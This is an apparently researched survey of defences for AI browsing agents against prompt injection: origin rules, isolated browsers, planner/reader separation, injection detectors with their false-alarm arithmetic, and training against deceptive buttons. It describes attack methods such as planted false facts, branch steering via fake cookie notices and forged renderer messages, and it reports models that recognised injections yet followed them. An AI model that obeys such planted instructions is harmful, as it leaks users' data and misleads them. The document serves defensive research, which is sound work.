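Chrome's lists control which sites an agent can use, but not which data it moves between them. Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule based on the contents of the chat. If the chat contains nothing from the web, the agent can send requests anywhere. Once the chat contains content from one origin, the agent can contact only that origin. If it contains content from two or more, the agent can't send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

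This rule would block most cross-site theft, but also most browsing. Search results come from many sites, so Trail of Bits would allow a search only when the chat has no web content yet. Taken literally, the rule would let the printer agent search for a driver but not open any of the results.

Wang and colleagues built a more flexible system, SOPGuard, which estimates where each piece of text came from. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin. When the agent produces something new, such as an average of several bank payments, SOPGuard prompts the model to list the data it used and copies the labels from that data to the result. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

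The researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. The share of runs in which their original attacks moved data between sites without permission fell to zero. Without SOPGuard, BrowserOS also leaked data when there was no attack. When the user asked the agent to write a summary of a page in a text box on that page, it included private content from an embedded frame every time.

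SOPGuard made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer. With GPT-5.4, for example, the average time on one benchmark rose from 132.4 to 135.1 seconds. Task scores did not change by a statistically significant amount, but five runs per benchmark may have been too few to detect a small loss. SOPGuard also costs more to run because it makes extra calls to the model.

The labels are the weak point because they depend on the model's judgement. An attacker can try to persuade the model that the private text came from the attacker's own page. If this works, SOPGuard won't flag the leak. When Wang and colleagues tried this, leaks increased only slightly, but they accept that better attacks may exist. Smaller models also labelled data less accurately.

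*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the more basic objection that origins are the wrong thing to track. An attacker on a shopping site could make an agent post the user's account details in a public review on the same site. The data never leaves its origin, so SOPGuard allows the post. Yet many legitimate tasks require moving data between origins, such as copying laptop specifications from several shops into a notes app.

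To test this, Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that once the model had read untrusted content, the attacker could choose its output. Under this assumption, between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. A real model would resist some of them, so these rates show how much of the protection still depends on the model, not how often SOPGuard would fail in use.

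### Giving the agent its own browser

A simpler way to protect private data is to keep it out of the agent's browser. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's web tools in a separate browser that can't use the user's cookies, history or stored data. Developers can do this in several ways:

| Setup | What the agent can reach | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browsing | Public pages | Anything that needs an account, such as checking an order |
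| Separate profile | Public pages and the few accounts the user signs in to there | Tasks that need the user's other accounts, saved data or open tabs |
| Disposable remote browser | Public pages and any account the user signs in to during the task | Use files on the user's computer or devices on the home network, or resume an old session |

The agent can do the printer task just as well while logged out, because anyone can download the driver. A remote browser could also find the driver, but it couldn't open the printer's settings page on the user's home network.

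A separate profile offers weaker protection than a remote browser if an attacker exploits a bug in the browser. Browsers normally run each website in its own process, so a hostile page that takes over one process can't reach the others. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues studied two open-source agentic browsers and seven agentic extensions. In all nine, a page that had taken over its process could send forged messages to the more privileged part of the agent, which treated them as instructions from the user. The researchers used this to retrieve a paper the victim had submitted to a conference and to send phishing emails in the victim's name.

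The attack doesn't need to fool the model, so training the model wouldn't stop it. It needs a serious browser bug, but Lee and colleagues found that bugs allowing this kind of takeover had appeared in Chrome at least once every two months on average. Trail of Bits adds that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. With a separate profile, the attacker would reach only the accounts in that profile, though the bug would still be on the user's computer. A remote browser moves that risk to another machine.

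OpenAI has made its remote browsers more convenient and less isolated since July 2025, when its *ChatGPT agent System Card* described an agent with a remote visual browser and a command-line tool with limited network access. In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* (2026), Voorhees tried a version that can use sites requiring a login without revealing the user's credentials to the model. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that since 2 December, "dots", which are ChatGPT assistants that keep working between chats, have been able to sign in with saved passwords. Once the user approves the login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

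Hiding the password from the model prevents a hostile page from stealing it, but doesn't protect the account. A hijacked agent doesn't need the password if its browser is already signed in. Signing in to email on a remote browser therefore brings back the private data that isolation was supposed to remove. The user can reduce the risk by signing in only for the task and signing out afterwards.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

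In most agents, the model that reads a page also chooses the next action. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that partly inspired Chrome's critic, splits this work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a complete plan before the agent opens anything. A reading model extracts information from pages but can't take actions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel booking in their email and add the dates to their calendar. The plan would be to search the inbox, extract the dates with the reading model, and create a calendar entry. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, only the reading model processes it, and that model can't add a step to the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, and that the software running it checks where data came from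 before each tool call. These checks matter because the email could still supply false dates.

CaMeL was originally designed for agents with a fixed set of tools, such as "send email". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a program with branches for everything that might appear there, such as a cookie notice or a menu that fails to open. When the program runs, the reading model reports what is on the screen, and the program takes the matching branch. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches in an earlier benchmark with fixed tools.

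The paper reports that this design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models when allowed five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the separation, the separated version solved 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. The choice of planning model affected the results most, so current models would probably do better.

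The design rules out tasks in which a page determines what to do next. A planner could prepare for a driver page that offers a choice of operating systems. But if the page listed three other updates to install first, in an order that depended on the printer's serial number, the agent couldn't follow those directions unless the plan already covered them. The same restriction applies to a request such as "do what my manager's email asks".

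An attacker can also exploit a branch already in the plan, an attack Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". Most plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers made an advertisement that looked like one. The reading model returned its position, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught only some of these advertisements. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a system that gives different parts of a plan different permissions, but lists recovery from unexpected screens as an open problem.

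Newer designs show the acting model only the trusted parts of a page. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces reviews, comments and advertisements with placeholders. The agent can ask a separate model about the hidden content, but it has to specify the type of answer, such as a number. It could therefore learn that a review gives four stars without reading the review. *Prismata* (2026) removes parts of the page that the task doesn't need and makes others read-only.

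SPIDES also uses placeholders, but lets the agent reveal the hidden text when a task depends on it. After the agent has read untrusted text, it needs the user's approval for any action that could affect an account. In the test by Zverev and colleagues, SPIDES blocked every attack and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With two of the five models, it completed more tasks than an agent with no defence, partly because hiding login details and phishing messages prevented some refusals by the models' own safety filters.

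However, SPIDES relies on website owners to label the trustworthy and private parts of their pages. Until many sites provide these labels, an agent using SPIDES would have to treat most of the web as untrusted. For the tests, the researchers labelled the sites themselves. SPIDES also asked the user for 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and the tests assumed that the user always recognised a dangerous request.

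### Why a confined agent can still give a wrong answer

Confining an agent doesn't prevent attackers from corrupting its answers, because they can do that without private data or a way to send data out. Trail of Bits used a planted document to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Another attack made an agent recommend an invented company that supposedly cut the cost of training AI by a factor of 100.

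A false page can still mislead a logged-out agent, because the page is public. Separating the models doesn't prevent this either, since the reading model can output a false claim, which the plan will pass on to the user. SPIDES explicitly allows the reading model's output to reach the user. Chrome's critic can veto buying a gift card when the user asked for a T-shirt, but if a fake review leads the planner to choose a worse T-shirt, the purchase still matches the user's request.

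The user may then act on the answer without the agent's restrictions. If a page convinces the printer agent that a malicious file is the official driver, the agent can't install the file while logged out, but it can give the user the link. The user might then download the file and run it on a computer that holds all of their data.

A false claim can also affect later tasks. Several of the browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested remembered content from earlier chats. Near the end of the experiments, they asked Comet which animals a fictional person named Alice liked, and it listed seven, drawn from earlier chats and pages. They warn that an agent could similarly remember a false phone number from a fake bank site and later give it to the user, no longer knowing where it came from. A developer can prevent this by starting each task with an empty memory, but the agent would also forget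 useful facts, such as which printer the user owns.

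## Scanning a page for hidden instructions

Confinement limits what a hijacked agent can do, but the hostile text still reaches the model and can corrupt its answer. A detector is meant to catch that text first. It is usually a separate model that reads each page and estimates whether the page contains a prompt injection. On the printer manufacturer's site, the detector would have to find the one forum comment addressed to AI agents.

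### Between loading a page and acting on it

Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, describe a detector designed for browsing agents. Some of them work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. Their system works as follows:

1. The developer marks every tool that can return outside text, such as the ones that open web pages, emails and uploaded files. When the agent uses a marked tool, the software starts a scan.
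2. The software takes the raw page and discards any summary that another model has added, since an attacker could have influenced the summary.
3. It cuts a long page into pieces and scans them all at once while the agent's model plans its next step, which hides most of the delay.
4. The detector scores each piece. If any score exceeds a threshold, the software treats the whole page as hostile.
5. The software replaces a hostile page with a short notice explaining the block, so that the agent changes course instead of loading the page again.

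The notice leaves out the details of the attack. Otherwise the agent might follow the injection while describing it to the user, or the attacker might learn from the description. One weakness of the design is that an attacker could split an injection between two pieces that each look harmless.

A detector has to be fast because a long task can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds per page, while a smaller model they trained for the job took less than one second.

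When a scan finds an attack, the system can adjust the agent's behaviour instead of blocking the page. Anthropic does this in its Claude extension for Chrome, with classifiers that look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements.

### Why harmless pages set off alarms

Ordinary web pages often contain instructions. The download page for a driver might include instructions to remove the old version, ignore a warning from the operating system and restart the computer. Out of context, any of these could be part of an attack.

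Some early detectors reacted to single words. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) found that a leading open-source detector flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, because it gave far too much weight to the word "ignore". They call this "over-defence". To measure it, they found words much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, and used a model to write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. None of the four open-source detectors they tested classified more than 60% of these sentences correctly, while random guessing would get 50%.

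To correct bias in their trained detector, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) first gave it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences from those words and added them to the training data. They published the final version under a new name in *PIGuard*, which reports that the detector beat the best existing one by 30.4% across several benchmarks.

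Newer models do much better on the same sentences. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two safety models raised no false alarms. Another, Granite, flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one suspicious word and 10.62% of those with three. But a detector that never flagged anything would also get a perfect score on this test.

Hidden instructions are harder to detect in whole pages than in single sentences. Zhang and colleagues added harmless elements that resemble common hiding places for injections, such as code comments, hidden form fields and invisible text for screen readers. With three of these on a page, average accuracy across more than 20 models fell from about 90% to 81%. Adding more made little difference. Only 44 test pages had no such elements, so the 90% figure is rough.

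Pages about prompt injection cause false alarms too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 known attack phrases. Of the 27,860 matches, only 12,075 (43%) were real injections. Many of the others were in tutorials, documentation or news articles. Google had the same problem in its scan, and used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the document before people reviewed the results.

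### Attacks without an obvious command

A detector can avoid false alarms by looking only for explicit commands, but it will then miss other attacks. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detection methods on text and images from published attacks on web agents. The best single text detector, which used GPT-4o, flagged 0.11% of harmless passages but caught only 27.65% of malicious ones.

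Detection rates varied widely between attacks. The GPT-4o detector caught more than 90% of some types of injection with explicit instructions. It caught less than 1% of malicious pop-ups, where other text obscured the command, and none of the passages that manipulated the agent without an explicit command. When the researchers rewrote a set of hostile comments to remove the explicit commands but keep the attacker's aim, the detection rate roughly halved.

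One detection method gives a model a secret string and tells it to repeat the string while ignoring the passage that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the string, it has probably followed an instruction in the passage. This method caught none of the attacks in Liu and colleagues' tests.

Hiding an injection from people can make it easier for software to find. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, detectors averaged about 91% accuracy when the injection was in a code comment or a hidden form field, but about 75% when a model had worked it into a visible paragraph. The hostile comment in the printer forum would be harder to catch if it read like an ordinary support tip.

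### Pages that differ only in the injection

A detector can also get good test results for the wrong reason. If the attacked pages in its training data come mostly from forums and the harmless ones from news sites, it may learn to recognise forums instead of hidden instructions.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this by using pairs of pages with the same content and user task, only one of which contains an injection. Of the 38,675 pairs in the dataset, 32,187 use injections found on live sites, and the rest use mostly artificial injections from the original BrowseSafe dataset. Like the earlier paper, this one has authors from Perplexity, which has a commercial interest in browser security.

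The live injections came from pages that a deployed browsing agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three models each judged every candidate page twice, and the researchers kept pages that received at least four of the six votes. They left the wording of each injection unchanged but replaced names, brands and other sensitive content around it with invented equivalents. They then made HTML, Markdown, accessibility-tree and screenshot versions of both pages in each pair.

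They used 29,500 pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of small detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. Training adjusts a detector to reduce its "loss", a number that measures how wrong it is. For each pair, the loss is:

loss = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ × softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is the clean one, and f is the detector's score. A higher score means that an attack is more likely, and a score of zero means 50%. The parts work as follows:

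- **BCE(f(x⁺), 1)** is ln(1 + e^(−f(x⁺))). BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. This term is large when the attacked page gets a low score.
- **BCE(f(x⁻), 0)** is ln(1 + e^(f(x⁻))), which is large when the clean page gets a high score. The ½ averages the two errors.
- **softplus(z)** is ln(1 + e^z), a smooth function that is close to zero when z is well below zero and rises with z. It penalises the detector unless the attacked page outscores the clean one by a comfortable margin.
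- **m** sets that margin and **λ** sets how much the comparison counts. For the text detector, m is 0.5 and λ is 0.75.

Suppose the attacked page scores 2 and the clean page scores 1. The detector ranks them correctly but would probably flag both. The average classification error is 0.72 and the comparison adds 0.36, for a total loss of 1.08. If the clean page's score falls to −2, the loss drops to 0.15.

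The comparison discourages the detector from relying on a page's topic. If the detector gives every forum page an extra point, both scores rise by one and their difference stays the same. The detector can reduce this part of the loss only by responding to the injection. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a detector trained without the comparison, so it's unclear how much the comparison helped.

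Once trained, the text detector reads one page at a time, with no clean copy for comparison. It scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest window score as the page's score.

### Error rates on HTML pages

Chen and colleagues tested BrowseSafe-Guard and 16 other models on 9,175 pairs that they had kept out of training. They report F1, which combines recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are right). A perfect F1 is 100. The following table gives a selection of the HTML results, with recall worked out from the paper's other figures:

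| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.35% | 97.95% | 98.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.03% | About 80% | 86.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.32% | 97% | 91.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.99% | 98% | 89.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.92% | 98% | 73.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.41% | 11% | 19.76 |

Judging a detector requires both its rate of missed attacks and its rate of false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost as few harmless pages as BrowseSafe-Guard, but only because it rarely flagged anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught as many attacks as BrowseSafe-Guard, but it also flagged two thirds of the harmless pages.

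BrowseSafe-Guard also costs much less to run, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models. Some general-purpose models also refuse to classify some pages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 18.23% of the clean HTML pages and 41.99% of the attacked ones.

The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it had trained on tens of thousands of similar pairs, while the other models received only written instructions. This advantage may not carry over to new kinds of attack. When Zhang and colleagues left some hiding places out of their earlier detector's training data, its F1 on those places fell from about 90 to 79.

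The dataset's real attacks also come only from pages that an existing classifier flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns, so it excludes injections that both methods missed. About 96% of the attacks use explicit wording, and only 398 use the camouflaged style that was hardest for earlier detectors. BrowseSafe-Guard's recall on the open web is therefore probably lower than 97.95%.

### How often an alarm is right

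In a test where half the pages contained an attack, 98.6% of BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms were correct. Harmless pages vastly outnumber hostile ones on the web, so most alarms there will be false even if the detector works as well as it did in the test.

Suppose one page in 1,000 is hostile and an agent opens 100,000 pages. The detector catches about 98 of the 100 hostile pages. It also flags 1.35% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 1,349. Only about 7% of its 1,447 alarms are correct.

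Over 50 harmless pages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9865^50, or about 49%, if the errors are independent. False alarms may cluster, though, because pages on the same site often share a layout.

| Detector | Alarms that are right if 1 page in 1,000 is hostile | Chance of a false alarm in 50 harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 6.8% | 49% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, higher threshold | 10.5% | 34% |
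| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.7% | Over 99.9% |

Chen and colleagues chose the higher threshold to reduce false alarms. It cuts the false-positive rate on HTML to 0.83% and barely affects recall. Even so, about nine in ten alarms would be wrong. For half of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

It also matters whether a published error rate applies to a whole page or to part of one. Liu and colleagues combined several text detectors, which wrongly flagged 2.48% of individual comments and issue reports. Each page had 6.7 such items on average, so the detectors would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages. BrowseSafe-Guard's 1.35% is a rate for whole pages.

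A false alarm can make a task fail when the agent has no other page to use. Chen and colleagues used BrowseSafe-Guard to screen Markdown pages for an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 6.93% of clean pages, and success on benign tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. Nearly every blocked page seems to have made a task fail, probably because each task depended on one particular page. An agent looking for a printer driver could often try another page, but not if the manufacturer's site is the only safe source.

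Nobody knows the true share of hostile pages. *BrowseSafe++* reports on 1,152,315 candidate pages that a classifier or a text pattern had already picked out as suspicious. After duplicates were removed, 58,036 of the remaining 1,092,957 pages, or 5.3%, had confirmed injections. The paper doesn't say how many pages the agent read in total, so its data can't give a base rate.

The candidates give a rough idea of how a real detector performs. The classifier flagged about 603,000 pages. Even if every confirmed injection was on one of those pages, only about one in ten flagged pages contained one. The company may have deliberately made the classifier sensitive, but the figure is consistent with the calculation above.

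Khodayari and colleagues provide a better starting point for a base rate. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among the 1.2 billion addresses they searched, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, only about one in 1,700 of BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms would identify a real injection. However, they searched for known phrases in a public archive, so they missed disguised attacks, most attacks in other languages, and pages that only agents see. They also counted harmless injections, such as requests that AI models not reuse a page's content. Agents also don't open pages at random, and one that spends its time on forums may encounter hostile text far more often.

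### The same page in a different form

A detector can perform differently on HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, even when all four contain the same injection. BrowseSafe-Guard did best on HTML:

| Form of the page | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 1.35% | 98.29 |
| Markdown | 7.40% | 93.26 |
| Accessibility tree | 5.77% | 92.98 |
| Screenshot | 6.08% | 93.32 |

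Reading a page as HTML rather than plain text may help a model spot hidden instructions, because HTML shows where text sits on the page and whether it is hidden. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing real injections, the models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% with HTML. This gap overstates the benefit of HTML, because 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error, mostly when the page was too long for the model.

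Raising the threshold reduces recall more with Markdown. BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate drops from 7.40% to 0.88%, but its recall falls from about 94% to 84%.

Some attacks are easier to catch in one form than another. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.70% of attacks in its best text format, but 87.68% when an alarm in any of the three text formats was enough to flag an attack. Liu and colleagues' text detectors caught almost none of the malicious pop-ups, but GPT-4o caught 75% of them in screenshots.

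Scanning every form of a page creates more chances for a false alarm, but the detector should at least scan each form that the agent's model receives. If the agent reads Markdown and looks at a screenshot, scanning only the HTML doesn't show how well the detector would do on either. Converting a page can also remove an injection, so an HTML scan might block a page that would have been safe for that agent.

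### Models that recognise an attack and follow it

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that telling an agent to watch for injections is an unreliable substitute for a separate detector. They gave 15 models two tests on the same attacked pages in Markdown. In one, the model classified the page as safe or hostile. In the other, it acted as an agent and carried out a user's task with the page in its context.

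The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases in the second test. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page in the first test, so failure to recognise the attack explains only about a quarter of the cases.

On average, the models caught about 78% of the attacks in Markdown, according to a calculation from the paper's accuracy figures. The 74.15% is only slightly lower, so the models could recognise the injections they followed almost as often as injections in general. This comparison is rough because it combines very different models, but it suggests that a model's ability to spot an injection is a poor predictor of whether it will resist.

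Models that catch injections about equally often can still differ in how often they follow them. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each caught 97% to 98% of the attacks in Markdown, but Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5. The figure was 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra.

These rates overstate the harm because the researchers counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including a change of tone or format, and told the agents to finish the task without asking for confirmation. A stricter test on seven agents counted an injection as successful only if it achieved the attacker's whole goal. The original injections succeeded in at most 4% of tasks, but they succeeded far more often after a program called BrowseSafe-Adapt revised them.

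The two tests were separate, so they don't show that a model noticed the attack while it was working. Khodayari and colleagues found six cases in 5,200 runs where a model pointed out the injection in its answer and still complied, for instance by switching to German. Such cases were very rare, but they show that noticing an injection doesn't always stop a model from following it. *ScamWorld* found the same problem with ordinary fraud in its tests on scam websites.

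A safer design asks a model with no task to finish and no tools to use whether the page contains hidden instructions, and has software block the page if it does. This could be the agent's own model in a separate call. If the software only warns the agent, the agent may continue anyway. Chrome's User Alignment Critic applies a similar separation to the agent's actions. But a separate detector also reads the attacker's text and will miss some attacks, so the agent's own model still has to be able to resist them.

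## Training agents to avoid traps without refusing good pages

Some hostile pages will get past any scanner, so developers also train agents to resist them. Many use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt with a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns whatever earns the reward, even if the developer intended something else.

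Suppose a developer trains the printer agent on download pages, some of which have a fake download button. If the agent earns one point for getting the right driver and nothing otherwise, it scores zero whether it clicks a fake button or gives up. It therefore learns to click whenever there is any chance of success, even when the button is probably fake.

If the agent instead loses a point for each fake button it clicks and earns nothing for finding the driver, it does best by never clicking, which avoids every fake button but also means it never finds a driver.

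A useful reward has to account for both the traps the agent clicks and the good buttons it rejects, and the developer has to decide how many good buttons the agent may reject to avoid one trap.

### DUDE

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, made falling for a trap cost ten times as much as rejecting a good button. Their system, DUDE, leaves the agent as it is and adds a second model that judges each click before it happens:

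1. The agent looks at a screenshot and proposes a point to click.
2. The judge receives the screenshot, the user's task and the proposed point. It labels the click legitimate, ineffective or deceptive, and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. An ineffective click is one that does nothing for the task, such as a click on blank space.
3. If the label is "legitimate", the software carries out the click. Otherwise, the agent has to try something else.

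Zhang and colleagues prepare the judge in two stages. The first is reinforcement learning on screens where people have marked the correct button and any trap. The software generates clicks at the centre of the correct button, the centre of the trap and a random point elsewhere, and rewards the judge for labelling these clicks correctly.

The second stage turns the judge's remaining mistakes into written guidance. Another model reads a batch of mistakes, along with the screenshots, and drafts advice, such as to be suspicious of boxes that are already ticked. The software adds the advice to the judge's instructions, then retests the judge on those mistakes and on some cases it had got right, to check whether the advice has made it worse. Mistakes that persist get priority in the next round.

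This guidance can be too cautious. One published example is to close pop-ups as soon as they appear, which would be wrong if the printer site used a pop-up to ask for the user's operating system.

For training and testing, the researchers built RUC, a set of 1,407 screens from news, booking, shopping and software sites. 910 of the screens are ordinary and 497 contain a trap. People collected 200 of the trap screens from real websites, and software generated the other 297. The traps are easy to see, covering 2.1% of the screen on average, compared with 0.8% for the correct buttons.

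### How much risk the reward accepts

The judge's reward for each click is:

- **Correct label:** γ
- **Wrong label:** −α × ω × γ

Here γ is the judge's stated confidence and ω is the severity of the mistake. The severity is 10 for approving a deceptive click, 1 for rejecting a good one, and between 1 and 2 for mislabelling an ineffective one. The term α adjusts the penalty according to the click's position and the size of the marked area.

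These numbers imply a threshold for approving a click. To find it, suppose that a click must be either legitimate or deceptive, that α is 1, and that the judge would be equally confident in either answer. Let *p* be the chance that the click is deceptive. Leaving out γ, which is the same on both sides, the average rewards are:

- **Approve:** (1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 1 − 11*p*
- **Reject:** *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

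Approving has the higher expected reward when 1 − 11*p* > 2*p* − 1, which means *p* is below 2/13, or about 15%. If both mistakes had a severity of 1, the expected reward for approving would be 1 − 2*p* and the threshold would be 50%.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a download button is fake. Approving it earns −2.3 on average and rejecting it earns −0.4, so the judge should reject the button even though it is probably real. More generally, if the severity for approved traps is *w*, the judge should approve a click only when the risk is below 2/(3 + *w*). A developer who wanted that threshold to be 5% would need a severity of 37.

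DUDE uses the same severity for every trap, so an unwanted newsletter counts as much as malware. A developer could improve on this by making the penalty depend on how much harm the trap does.

The threshold is also only approximate because α varies between screens. Zhang and colleagues say α reduces the penalty for ambiguous clicks near the edge of a marked area, but in their printed formula α increases that penalty.

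The judge's stated confidence is not a reliable probability either. When *p* is between 1/11 and 1/2, both answers lose points on average, so the judge does best by reporting the lowest confidence it can. Outside that range, it does best by reporting the highest confidence it can. An agent that used this number to decide when to consult its user could easily be misled.

The researchers trained judges with parts of the reward removed to find out which parts mattered. The judge trained with the full reward approved 9.75% of traps and got 55.9% of labels correct. The judge trained without the severity weights approved 27.53% of traps and got 51.4% of labels correct. This suggests the weights made the judge safer without making it less accurate.

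However, a judge trained with a reward based only on confidence approved just 12.37% of traps. Either the parts of the reward interact or the results vary a lot between training runs, so the benefit of the severity weights might be closer to three percentage points than eighteen.

### What a weak judge costs

Zhang and colleagues tested DUDE with two judges. The following results are for an agent running on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model designed to operate screens, over 200 tasks:

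| Judge | Tasks completed | Agent deceived | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 23.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.5% | 0% | 64.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 58.0% | 1.5% | 40.5% |

The smaller judge prevented all 47 deceptions, but the agent completed 16 fewer tasks than it did without a judge, probably because the judge rejected many good clicks. A user whose agent now finished only about a third of its tasks might turn the protection off, even though the trade is excellent by DUDE's own ten-to-one standard.

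The larger judge let through three deceptions, and the agent completed 29 more tasks than it had alone. This judge was the same model as the agent, so the improvement didn't require a more capable model. Whether the safeguard increased or reduced the number of completed tasks depended on the quality of the judge.

### Problems with the DUDE results

The other two agents in the study failed most of their tasks for reasons unrelated to deception. GLM-4.6V-Flash completed 9.5% of tasks on its own and fell for traps in 4.0%. In the remaining 86.5%, it mostly clicked on places that did nothing. With the larger judge, it completed 60.5% of tasks and fell for traps in 1.5%.

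The judge therefore helped this agent mainly by prompting it to try again after a useless click. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and fairly count it as an extra benefit. But the number of deceptions fell only from eight to three, so most of the improvement in task success is weak evidence of resistance to traps. The UI-TARS agent provides much better evidence because it was deceived often enough for a large drop to be visible.

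The test may also have contained few traps. The part of RUC set aside for testing has only 74 deceptive screens. If all 200 tasks came from that part, at least 126 had no trap.

Small counts also make it hard to tell what each stage of DUDE contributes. An agent running on Qwen3-VL-4B was deceived 4 times out of 200 with neither stage, 11 times with reinforcement learning alone, 9 times with written guidance alone, and never with both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each stage corrects a weakness in the other. A simpler explanation for the increases is that the agent became more capable and so reached more traps. Reinforcement learning alone raised its task completion rate from 6.5% to 28.0%.

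The written guidance helped a closed-source model that had no further training. Its task success rose from 54.12% to 62.50%, and the rate at which it was deceived fell from 25.00% to 19.38%. This improvement is smaller than UI-TARS's, but a developer can add guidance to a model without access to its weights.

RUC's screens are static images, and a task ends when the agent clicks the correct button. The test therefore can't include traps that develop over several pages, such as a shop that adds a warranty to the basket before checkout.

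The paper's step counts are also inconsistent. The paper says each agent could take at most three steps per task, but two of the three averaged more than 25 without DUDE. The researchers count a deceived run as ten steps, which can't explain an average above ten. The agents must have had a higher limit in at least some runs. If the limit differed between the runs with and without DUDE, the comparison of task success would be unfair. The paper's claim that DUDE cut the average time per task from 218 to 48 seconds also depends on these runs.

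### Training a model to prefer the user's request

DUDE deals with deceptive buttons. *SecAlign* (2024) introduced a way to train the agent's own model to ignore planted instructions. It uses preference training, in which the model sees two possible answers to the same input and learns to favour one.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple training example. The user asks for a recipe for a named dish. The data contains the word "omelette", followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is a history of yoga. Software can produce thousands of such examples without human labelling, because the preferred answer is always the one that answers the user's request.

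For each example, training reduces the following loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability before training. The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities.

At the start of training, π and π₀ are equal, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. With β set to 1, the loss falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga history.

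This loss doesn't measure whether the model can still do ordinary work. Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign severely damaged Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that use tools such as email and file storage, and on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks. The following table also includes two partial fixes and Meta-SecAlign, their complete version:

| Training | AgentDojo benign task success | AgentDojo attack success | WASP benign task success |
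|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% | 62.2% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 45.9% |
| SecAlign with the model's own answers | 15.5% | 0% | 48.6% |
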